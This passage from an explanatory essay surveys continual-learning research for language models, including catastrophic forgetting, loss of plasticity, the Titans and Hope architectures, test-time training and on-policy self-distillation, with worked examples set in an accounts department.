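In the payment model, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0, because w₂ had no effect on domestic predictions. The penalty holds w₁ at 10 and leaves w₂ free to move, so training on foreign invoices alone now ends at (10, 10).

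In real networks, few weights have an importance of exactly zero. After dozens of tasks, most weights matter to at least one task, which leaves little freedom to learn new tasks. The formula also treats each weight separately, although weights usually matter in combination.

Sutton's proposal to give every weight its own learning rate has a similar effect. If w₂'s learning rate were 100 times w₁'s, training on foreign invoices would end at about (10.1, 9.9). Sutton told Sequoia Capital that most weights would have tiny learning rates, so a new example would change the network only in the right places. The network would learn these rates along with everything else, which is why Javed thinks it has to train with them from the beginning.

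Elastic weight consolidation gives some reason to doubt that requirement. It estimates each weight's importance after ordinary training, so a developer could in principle use such estimates to set the step sizes of an existing model. Step sizes learned over a whole training run might work much better, but that would not make them necessary, and Sutton and Javed have not yet published a comparison at the scale of a language model.

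### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories of picture apart. The network kept its weights from one task to the next. They measured only how well it learned the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score.

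The network got worse at learning new tasks, even though the tasks didn't get harder. A 2023 preprint of the work reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. After thousands of tasks, the network learned the next one less well than a new network would have.

A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different features of a picture. During long training, some units stop responding to anything, others begin to duplicate each other, and the weights tend to grow large. Sutton describes this as the initial randomness getting used up.

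Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding randomness. It scores each hidden unit by how active it has been and how large its outgoing weights are, and periodically replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units with new ones. A new unit has random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's predictions. The algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning through the whole sequence.

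The result matters because it shows that ordinary training can fail even when the network doesn't have to remember anything. It is less clear whether this applies to language models, because the networks were tiny by comparison and the experiment switched abruptly from one task to another. Lampinen notes that some researchers think these abrupt switches cause much of the problem. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range, can both reduce the problem substantially, and language models commonly use both.

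Continual backpropagation is also a poor argument for a new architecture, since it changes only how a network trains. It could even make forgetting worse by replacing units that are rarely used but still needed. In an accounting model, for example, a unit used only for the annual audit might look useless for eleven months.

### Whether larger models forget less

Lampinen's main argument is that the usual way of building a language model would fail if forgetting were still catastrophic. The stages of training use very different data, yet a model that has just finished reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can still write a sonnet or name the capital of Peru.

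He thinks scale explains much of this. Older research on continual learning used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of size in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022). They trained networks of different widths on sequences of image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. Wider networks forgot less, partly because the weight changes for one task overlapped less with those for another. In the payment model, this would be like giving domestic and foreign invoices more weights of their own.

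Pretraining seems to help too. In *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022), Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues trained image models on one set of categories and then on another. Large pretrained models forgot much less than models trained from random weights, and the advantage grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining data. Again, representations of different categories overlapped less in the larger pretrained models.

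Pretraining itself is a severe test of memory. A model may read about a rare disease once, then train on billions of other tokens before the disease comes up again. In a recent preprint, Lampinen and his co-authors argue that larger models learn more than smaller ones mainly because they can remember such rare material until it appears again.

Some apparent forgetting is also shallow. Lampinen cites studies in which a network did badly on an old task although its internal layers still held most of the relevant information. Retraining the output layer restored the ability fairly easily. This is encouraging for a developer who can do the retraining, but a customer whose assistant has stopped recognising odd invoices still can't use the ability until someone does.

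A weakness of the argument from the training pipeline is that the pipeline has only a few stages and developers watch each one closely. They also use replay, which means mixing data from earlier training into later training. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022, the model got worse at several standard language tests, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in text from pretraining. So language models do forget between stages, but little enough for developers to manage.

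A loss that is tolerable over five stages could be ruinous over a year of nightly updates. This table assumes that every update removes the same share of what remains of an old ability and that nothing restores it:

| Loss per update | Left after 5 updates | Left after 250 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 98% |

A nightly update should do less damage than a whole training stage because it changes the weights much less, and replay could repair some of the loss. But we can't tell from the pipeline's success which row applies to a model that learns every day.

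There is also evidence, mentioned in Transformer, that larger language models may forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023), Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks, and the larger ones lost more of their general abilities. They suggest that this may be because the larger models were better to begin with. For example, a model that falls from 70 points to 58 loses twice as many points as one that falls from 40 to 34, but most people would still prefer to use it.

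Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a model with 1 billion weights. After the same fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found that a longer-trained model was more sensitive to any change in its weights. This is consistent with the finding that pretrained models forget less than untrained ones, but it means more pretraining is not always better for a model that has to keep learning.

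Lampinen says that scale, pretraining and standard precautions have substantially reduced both problems without eliminating them. Those precautions include penalising a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training on the model's own outputs also seems to limit forgetting. The evidence supports his claim for a modest number of careful updates. Nobody has published an equivalent of the ImageNet experiment for a frontier language model, which would involve thousands of updates in a row and a test of both old and new abilities after each one.

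### How Titans memorises while it reads

Architects of new networks take another approach, which is to give the model a part that can change safely during use. Much of this work belongs to test-time training. The memory module in *Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, is a small neural network, called M here, beside a transformer that looks only at the recent text. For each new token, the system goes through these steps:

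1. Two matrices that stay fixed during use turn the token into a key k and a value v. The key is what the memory will look up, and the value is what it should return.
2. The memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².
3. The system calculates the gradient of that error, which shows how the memory's weights should change. A large gradient means that the token was surprising.
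4. It combines the new surprise with recent surprise: Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ.
5. It fades the old memory a little and adds the change: Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.
6. To read the memory, the system turns the current text into a query q and calculates M(q) without changing any weights.

The values η, θ and α depend on the token. They control how long surprise lasts, how much the new token counts, and how much the memory forgets.

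Suppose the memory is a single weight m, so that M(k) = m × k, and m starts at 0. If the key is 1 and the value is 4, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × 1 = −8. With θ at 0.1 and no fading, m rises to 0.8. If the same pair comes up again and η is 0.5, half of the previous change carries over (0.4) and the new gradient adds 0.64, so m rises to 1.84. After a few more repetitions, the memory returns a value close to 4.

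The model carries surprise over from earlier text because what follows a striking event may be worth remembering even if it is predictable. For example, an email announcing that a supplier has changed banks is surprising, but the model will need the account number that follows.

The memory's starting weights, the two matrices and the rules for setting η, θ and α all come from ordinary training before release. This training teaches the system how to memorise, and the memory then memorises during use. Unlike a KV cache, the memory stays the same size as it processes more tokens, and Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens. Their models had 170 million to 760 million weights, and the largest trained on 30 billion tokens.

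Titans protects old knowledge by keeping it in fixed weights, which leaves open how the model would permanently learn anything held in its memory. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related memory module, uses the term "test time memorization" because what the module learns typically doesn't outlast the current context.

An independent test was also discouraging. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design at a small scale because Google had not released its code and the paper left several details unclear. The memory helped, raising a ranking score on a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established system without such a memory scored 0.45. Splitting the text into short chunks had hurt the design's performance, and the memory made up for most of that loss.

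Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the transformer and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, its scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training they slowly fell. One possible reason is that the frozen matrices kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed. Their models were weak, with about 5% accuracy at filling in missing words, so a larger one might do better. But the result is a warning that a module can change its weights without learning anything useful.

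### How Hope updates layers at different rates

*Nested Learning* introduces Hope, a model intended to have memory between temporary and permanent. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Hope replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates.

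Suppose there are three blocks, which update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. Between updates, a block's weights stay fixed while the system adds up the changes that its recent tokens call for. At the end of its interval, the block makes all of those changes at once. Over 4,096 tokens, the fast block changes 256 times, the middle block 16 times and the slow block once. Formally, block ℓ has an interval C and changes by

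θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ)

where the sum runs over the last C tokens.

The fast block can learn a new fact quickly but is also likely to forget it quickly. The slow block changes less often, so it may retain facts the fast block has forgotten. In some versions, the fast block's starting weights also depend on what the slower levels have learned, so it can recover some of the lost knowledge.

The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a more elaborate form of Titans. The matrices that produce keys and values in Titans stay fixed after training. Hope replaces these matrices and the learning rates with small memories that change during use, so the model can alter how it learns as well as what it has stored.

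The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and saw 100 billion tokens. It did well on general language tests but much worse than a transformer when it had to retrieve exact details:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on language and common-sense tests (1.3 billion weights) | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding one of several planted items in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
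| Extracting details from documents (the FDA test) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope-Attention, a variant that keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward layers, scored 60.8 on the planted-items test, almost the same as the transformer.

Hope-Attention also matters because a developer can start from an existing model's weights, which puts the change somewhere between steps 2 and 3 on the four-step scale. *Nested Learning* describes converting the feed-forward layers of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, into blocks that update at different rates. The converted models were then trained on another 15 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Critics of Hope often cite a figure of 1.3 billion weights, but it covers only the models trained from scratch.

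### Learning Manchu and Kalamang

The converted models did best on three tests in which a system learns new categories of text in sequence, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. They beat elastic weight consolidation, ordinary in-context learning, and a method that uses a separate external learner. But learning categories in sequence is the narrow exercise that Mitchell and colleagues said the field should move beyond.

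Another experiment used two languages that the models would have seen little of. Manchu is a nearly extinct language of northeastern China, and Kalamang, an Indonesian language, has fewer than 200 speakers. In one condition, each model learned a single language from material in its context and translated phrases into English. In the other, it learned both languages one after the other and then translated from both.

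With ordinary in-context learning, performance in the second condition fell almost to what the model could do from pretraining alone. Each additional level of memory improved Hope's performance, and with three additional levels, it nearly matched what ordinary in-context learning had achieved on one language at a time.

This is good evidence that updating at several rates reduces interference, because the improvement grew with the number of levels, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier model needs the design. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary frontier model with a long context window, had learned to translate Kalamang from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences about as well as a person given the same material. A model like that might well have room in its context window for a Manchu grammar too. The experiment with several update rates also covers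 only two languages, and its main comparison is with a model that has no notes and no replay.

### Test-time training with a standard transformer

Later work makes the case for a new architecture look even weaker. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, treats reading a long text as a continual learning problem and uses an almost standard transformer to solve it. The model's attention covers only the most recent text. As the model reads, it keeps training on the text by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but updates only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.

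The method is called end-to-end because the model trains before release on the same objective it uses while reading. Titans trains its memory to match keys with values, in the hope that this will help the model predict text. The end-to-end method instead searches directly, during training before release, for starting weights from which a few updates will improve the predictions.

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens, a larger test than Hope's training from scratch. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, the model's predictions improved just as a full-attention transformer's did, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. Like Hope, it was much worse than the transformer at finding an exact detail in a long text. Its weights also return to their starting values after each document, which erases the updates.

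A fairly ordinary transformer can learn within a single text by changing its own weights, if developers train it to do so. This is mostly a step 2 change. Neither this method nor Titans or Hope has been shown to keep a model learning for 250 working days without a reset.

### Is forgetting a little less enough?

Bing Liu thinks Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less, and that is a fair description of the results. *Nested Learning* itself says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited size has to compress what it learns and sometimes has to forget to make room. Gabe Goodhart of IBM also told the company's own publication that the results don't resolve the problem, though he thought they showed a way to reduce interference.

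How much this criticism matters depends on how many updates the model has to go through. In the table above, cutting the loss per update from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of an ability that remains after 250 updates from 8% to 78%. A series of ordinary improvements could therefore make a useless system usable. An experiment with two languages can't show whether Hope has achieved this, because a loss of 0.1% would be too small to detect in it.

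A model should also be able to forget some things. The accountant ought to stop using a supplier's old bank details and the menus of software her company has replaced. A model that preserved everything perfectly would have trouble doing the same, and the penalty in elastic weight consolidation protects old habits whether or not they are still useful.

Liu's other objections are harder to answer. He told Transformer that these systems still need careful coordination of which parts to update and when, and that several learning systems working in parallel can become "really hard to control", because nobody knows which one made a mistake. Less forgetting would solve neither problem, and people would still have to package the data. The training text may be another obstacle, since books and web pages seldom record someone failing at a job, getting feedback and gradually improving. A memory that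 learned how to memorise from such text will probably be better at storing facts than at building skills.

Behrouz's doubt that his method is enough deserves some weight, since he has every reason to be optimistic about it. But he was talking about continual learning as a whole, which includes choosing what to learn and forming new skills. He could be right even if Hope, or something simpler, were enough to solve forgetting.

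Forgetting is now only a weak argument for a new architecture. It looked like a fundamental problem when researchers used small networks and often ruled out keeping the old data. Frontier developers have large networks and still have the training data. They can test each update on old tasks before releasing it, and return to the previous weights if the update did harm. For a model updated every night or every week, forgetting looks like a quality-control problem that is difficult and perhaps expensive, but has several remedies that work on existing models.

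The case for a new architecture is stronger for a system that has to learn from each experience as it happens, with no old data to rehearse and no time to test the result. Dohare told Transformer that many academics have robots in mind as well as language models, and robots encounter far more that is new to them. Such a system might need layers that change at different speeds, or a separate learning rate for each weight. Even then, the Llama conversions suggest that a developer might be able to add some of these features to an existing model.

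## How to turn a session's experience into a weight update

A developer that can keep a model from forgetting still has to decide what each update should teach. Suppose a model has spent a week in the shipping company's accounts department. It processed 300 invoices, argued with two suppliers and closed the month's books a day late. The developer wants the model to do this job better on Monday, and has only the record of that week to work from.

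Three hundred invoices are very little to train on. Nobody scored most of the work, and the company may not learn whether the accounts were right, which matters most, until the audit. Nobody can rerun the week to see whether a politer email would have kept the second supplier. Missing scores are a common problem. In a talk on AI Engineer's website (2026), Denton points out that business requests often have neither a reference answer nor a full list of what a good answer should contain.

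The shortage of data matters because training uses data so inefficiently. Patel roughly estimates that models are one millionth as sample-efficient as people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he doubts that labs have improved sample efficiency much in recent years, and thinks they have mostly collected more and better data instead. A model can pick up a supplier's habits from one email in its context, but training the same habits into the weights usually takes many examples, which a single job may never provide.

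### Checkable tasks and repeatable tasks

Patel thinks AI has been slow to learn to operate a computer because the tasks are hard to repeat. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but he argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can have the model attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. In programming, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the same software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout.

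| | Easy to repeat | Hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Fixing a bug that an automatic test detects | Winning an election |
| **Hard to check** | Writing an essay in a particular person's style | Keeping a supplier's goodwill |

Developers can make some computer tasks repeatable by building copies of programs such as Gmail and Slack. This takes a lot of labour now, but Patel expects better coding models to do it, so computer use may improve soon. He sees no similar solution for building a business or winning a court case, where the result takes months or years and depends on people who won't start again. An accounts department has both kinds of work. A developer could save last month's invoices and have a model assign them to ledger accounts many times over, but could not rerun a dispute over a late payment.

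GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for RLVR, shows why repetition matters so much. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely. With only one attempt, the reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but it is then harder to tell whether a result reflects skill or luck.

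### What the transcript and the thumbs up leave out

The simplest update would be to continue pretraining the model on the week's transcript. The model would learn to reproduce everything in it, including the suppliers' email signatures and its own mistakes. Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by reciting what happened each day.

An experiment with news supports him. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the text of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training data ended. When they then asked it questions about the events, only 9% of its answers got every detail right.

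Supervised fine-tuning on good examples works better, but the examples show only what an expert did. If the model makes a mistake the expert would never make, it ends up in a situation the examples don't cover and can make further mistakes.

The thumbs up that Patel imagines at the end of the week has the opposite weakness: it is about the model's own work but carries almost no information about it. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and only if both answers were equally likely. If the user approves 99 weeks in 100, the average falls to 0.08 bits. A model that uses 5 million tokens a day would have to work out which of the 25 million tokens in a five-day week led to the approval. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives a smaller example, in which a model learns that "21" was the wrong answer to a math problem, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an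 arithmetic mistake.

### Training a model to do without its notes

On-policy self-distillation tries to get more out of the same week by training the model to behave as if the record were still in its context. The developer goes through these steps:

1. It gives the model a task, x, without the record of the week. The model writes an answer, y. In this role the model is the student.
2. It gives the same model the task, the student's answer and the extra context, c. In this role the model is the teacher. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. At each token of the student's answer, it calculates how likely it would have thought every possible next token.
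3. Training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each token and changes the weights to bring the student's closer.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats. Afterwards the model works without the context.

The method is on-policy because the student trains on answers it wrote itself. The loss for one answer is

L(θ) = Σₜ Σᵥ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

where t runs over the tokens in the answer and v over every token the model could have written at that point. P is the student's probability, given x and the answer so far. Q is the teacher's, given c as well. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. Training treats Q as fixed, so only the student moves.

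Suppose the week's record shows that a supplier bills in euros. The student, without the record, has to say how to pay this supplier and writes "Pay in dollars". If each word is one token and only a few alternatives are possible, the numbers might be these:

| Token written | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay 80%, Hold 20% | Pay 75%, Hold 25% | 0.007 |
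| in | in 90%, by 10% | in 90%, by 10% | 0 |
| dollars | dollars 70%, euros 20%, pounds 10% | dollars 10%, euros 85%, pounds 5% | 1.142 |

The loss for the last token is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 1.362 − 0.289 + 0.069 = 1.142

More than 99% of the loss comes from the one wrong word. GRPO would have given all three words the same advantage, even though "Pay" and "in" were correct.

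Shenfeld and colleagues found that training worked better with P and Q swapped in the formula. Each option's score then changes in proportion to Q − P, so "dollars" falls by 0.60, "pounds" falls by 0.05 and "euros" rises by 0.65. If training could move the scores directly by those amounts, the student's probabilities would become 45% for dollars, 44% for euros and 11% for pounds. Real training changes weights that many other answers also depend on, so it takes smaller steps.

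Feedback on every token can save a lot of computing power. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that, by Thinking Machines' own figures, a mathematics model trained this way reached 70% on a competition test in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 with reinforcement learning. The training used a separate teacher model, which an employer trying to teach its best model wouldn't have.

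One weakness is that the teacher has to judge the whole answer, including whatever follows a mistake. If the student looks up the dollar exchange rate after a mistake, the teacher is grading a step it would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onwards.

Self-distillation is better suited than RLVR to learning from a week at work because it needs neither an automatic check nor a second attempt at the original events. It also starts from the existing model's weights, so if it worked with a frontier model on the job, that would count as step 2 of the four-step scale.

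### What self-distillation has achieved so far

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the main test of the method for continual learning. For each question, their teacher was given an expert demonstration, a good answer to that same question, rather than a week's record. They taught a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three skills: answering undergraduate chemistry questions, choosing the right call to a software tool, and reasoning about medical cases. After each skill, they measured how much of the model's general ability remained, using six standard tests that covered knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions.

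They compared self-distillation with three other methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The second, DFT, reweights the demonstrations so that they act more like the model's own answers. In the third, which Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) also describes, the developer fine-tunes the model and then uses its earlier version as a teacher to restore what it lost.

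| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine | General ability after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 42.9% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.2% | 63.2% | 35.5% | 53.4%, 56.0%, 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning and repair | 66.0% | 63.1% | 35.6% | 60.2%, 63.7%, 62.6% |
| DFT | 54.8% | 64.2% | 36.2% | 60.2%, 60.8%, 64.0% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 70.6% | 40.2% | 64.5%, 65.4%, 65.4% |

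The model learned every skill better with self-distillation than with fine-tuning. Its average score for general ability fell by 0.1 to 1 point, compared with 5 to 12 points with fine-tuning. Its score for following instructions fell more than the average after training on chemistry, from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with fine-tuning.

When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones if it was trained with self-distillation. With fine-tuning, each skill got worse as soon as training on another began. But three skills are a short sequence. Chemistry training removed about 1.5% of the model's general ability. If each of 52 weekly updates removed that share of what remained, and nothing restored it, about 45% would be left after a year. At the rate of loss from training on the other two skills, about 92% would be left. The experiment can't show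 how much ability a smaller weekly update would remove.

In the tool-use test, the model solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and 100% when it saw a demonstration for each one. Showing it a demonstration was close to giving it the answer, so the 100% shows that the model could follow a good answer well enough to teach from it, but not that it had learned to use tools in general. The researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The better measure of learning is the 70.6% that the student scored on new examples after training, without demonstrations.

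On the disaster articles, self-distillation gave fully correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning scored 80%. A model that looked up the right article for every question scored 91% on the first measure and 100% on the indirect questions. Retrieval was still slightly better for plain facts, and it didn't change the weights.

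The disaster experiment also depended on questions and answers that GPT-5 had written in advance. When the teacher saw the article but not the answer, the share of fully correct results fell from 89% to 75%. The model in the accounts department would have to write its own questions about the week, or get someone to correct its work.

The experiment is evidence that, given good examples, a model can learn a new skill with far less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning causes. It does not show that a model can learn from little data, since the medical training set had about 20,000 examples, while the department produced 300 invoices. Self-distillation also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took four times as long.

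### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers

There are usually many ways to do a task well, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to arrive at one of the closer ones. It can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes, so it makes the good ones more frequent. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards its training examples, even if the model's own way of doing the task was just as good.

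They demonstrated this with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. If the network labels a 4 as "4", reinforcement learning doesn't push it to change that answer, because it is already correct. But if the training labels use "0" for every even digit, fine-tuning forces the network to change its answer to "0", which can damage other abilities, in this case recognising pictures of clothes.

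The researchers measured how far each trained network's answers on the new task had moved from the original ones, again using KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot, and 71% in language models with 3 billion weights. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for between 34% and 58% of the variation in the small network. That is a little surprising, because many methods, including elastic weight consolidation, try to limit forgetting by holding weights in place.

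To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) came to the same conclusion and also found that generating a new batch of answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting. This takes much less compute than generating answers at every step and would fit a nightly update well.

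Training on the model's own answers helps only because it keeps the model close to its original behavior. *RL's Razor* worked out which correct labels were closest to the small network's original answers, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Self-distillation should therefore cause little forgetting if the teacher stays close to the student. The teacher did stay close in the tool-use test, where its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

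A teacher can also change the student a great deal. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), in which the teacher sees a successful attempt or feedback such as an error message. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO had raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of training, that score had fallen back to 34%, and the tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before training. When the teacher changed more quickly, the model's scores fell to almost zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its original score in every category.

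This is strong evidence that self-distillation does not reliably prevent forgetting. GRPO isn't necessarily the better choice for learning from a week at work, though, because it needs a reward and repeated attempts. The realistic alternative for the accounts department is ordinary fine-tuning, which self-distillation beat in the earlier test. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on their four subjects with the demonstration-based method, so we don't know whether it would hold up better. They did partly reverse the forgetting by keeping half of the weight change from the mathematics stage, and only its strongest components. This restored most of what the model had lost on logic puzzles but cut its mathematics score from 56% to 50%.

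### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to hesitate, which is a problem if the student copies its confidence without having its information.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models, giving the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. All five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the least affected lost less than a point. When their answers were limited to a short length, the trained models did as well as before or better. They did worse when they had room to think for longer and didn't use it.

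The trained models used fewer words associated with checking, such as "verify", which fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. They also used slightly fewer words associated with backtracking or doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". In individual answers, the researchers found that the teacher with the solution had marked down phrases like "But wait", even in an answer that went on to be correct.

A control experiment suggests that the extra information caused the problem. The smallest model improved to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher saw them. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't proved that less checking caused the lower scores. They also tested only mathematics, not continual learning.

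Suppose an accounts department's record for the week shows that an invoice from a new supplier was genuine. The teacher has access to that record, so it doesn't call the supplier to check. The student learns to skip the call, and the next month it skips the call for a fraudulent invoice.

Reasoning models don't always degrade this way. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on the medical questions, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became only about 9% shorter. Fine-tuning instead lowered its accuracy to 23.5%. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the full solution. This suggests giving the teacher a short hint, as Cursor does when training Composer 2.5, rather than the whole record of the session.

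Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, also question whether the lessons carry over to new problems. SDPO had earlier shown large gains in programming, but those tests used the same problems the model had trained on, with some of the automatic checks held back. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested three models on problems they hadn't seen, SDPO lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. Training in one field could also hurt performance in others. SDPO training in biology raised an 8-billion-weight model's biology score from 30.5% to 52.5%, but lowered its average in chemistry, physics, materials science and tool use by 12.8 points.

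A company might tolerate some of this. Its accounts department sees the same suppliers every month, and getting better at familiar problems is a large part of what it wants. But if the model learned the department's invoices and became worse at reasoning about everything else, the gain would not be worth the loss, and the problem would appear with the first unfamiliar invoice.

### What the model can already learn in context

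The teacher is limited by how well the model uses its context. If a model that has read the whole week's record still can't tell why an invoice is odd, the record won't improve its predictions, and there will be nothing to distil.

On the chemistry questions, self-distillation worked better with larger models. With 3 billion weights, the model learned too little from the demonstrations to be a useful teacher, and self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning. It beat fine-tuning by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. Frontier models are far larger and much better at learning in context, so they should make better teachers, but results from three sizes of one model family can't show how far the trend continues.

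Because of this dependence, if Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't form deep new concepts from what it reads, a single round of self-distillation can't put them into the weights either. Repeated rounds might do more, because each week's teacher would start with what the student had learned the week before. The most important open question about the method is probably whether small gains or errors would build up over these rounds, and sequences of three or four tasks are too short to answer it.

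Self-distillation is also less effective for large changes of behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use the method to get a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't already do so, though RLVR had already made that change in other models. Self-distillation therefore seems better suited to teaching a model how a particular company does things than to teaching it a new way of thinking.

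### Rehearsing in a simulation

Dreaming, Patel's more speculative idea, would make up for the lack of data by having the model practise in a simulation that it builds itself. OpenAI's memory feature of the same name is unrelated. After a week in the accounts department, the model would write a program that imitated the department's software, suppliers and deadlines. It could then repeat work that can't be repeated in the real department, going through thousands of simulated months and training on the results.

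Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games. He says that if it and a person new to a game each had two hours with it, the program would probably win. For every step of the real game, EfficientZero played dozens of simulated games, so it needed little real experience but a lot of computing power. A lab with plenty of computing power but little data about one customer might gladly make the same trade.

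But an accounts department, unlike an Atari game, has no fixed rules and no score. The simulated suppliers would behave as the model already predicts suppliers behave. If its predictions about fraudsters were wrong, ten thousand rounds of practice could leave it very confident but trained on the wrong kind of fraud. Patel admits that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game, and he gives no example of the idea working outside games.

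If dreaming did work, it would still be a step 2 change, as long as the system that practised was a pretrained language model. A developer could test it fairly easily by holding back one real month of the department's invoices, letting the model rehearse using the others, and checking whether the rehearsal improved its work on the held-back month.

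## What it takes to run a model whose weights keep changing

Suppose self-distillation or some other method works, and a model is better at the job after its week in the accounts department. The developer still has to run the improved model, and perhaps a different version for every other customer. The developer also has to keep each customer's confidential information separate, notice when someone teaches a model something harmful, and work out whether last month's safety tests still apply.

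### What a private copy costs

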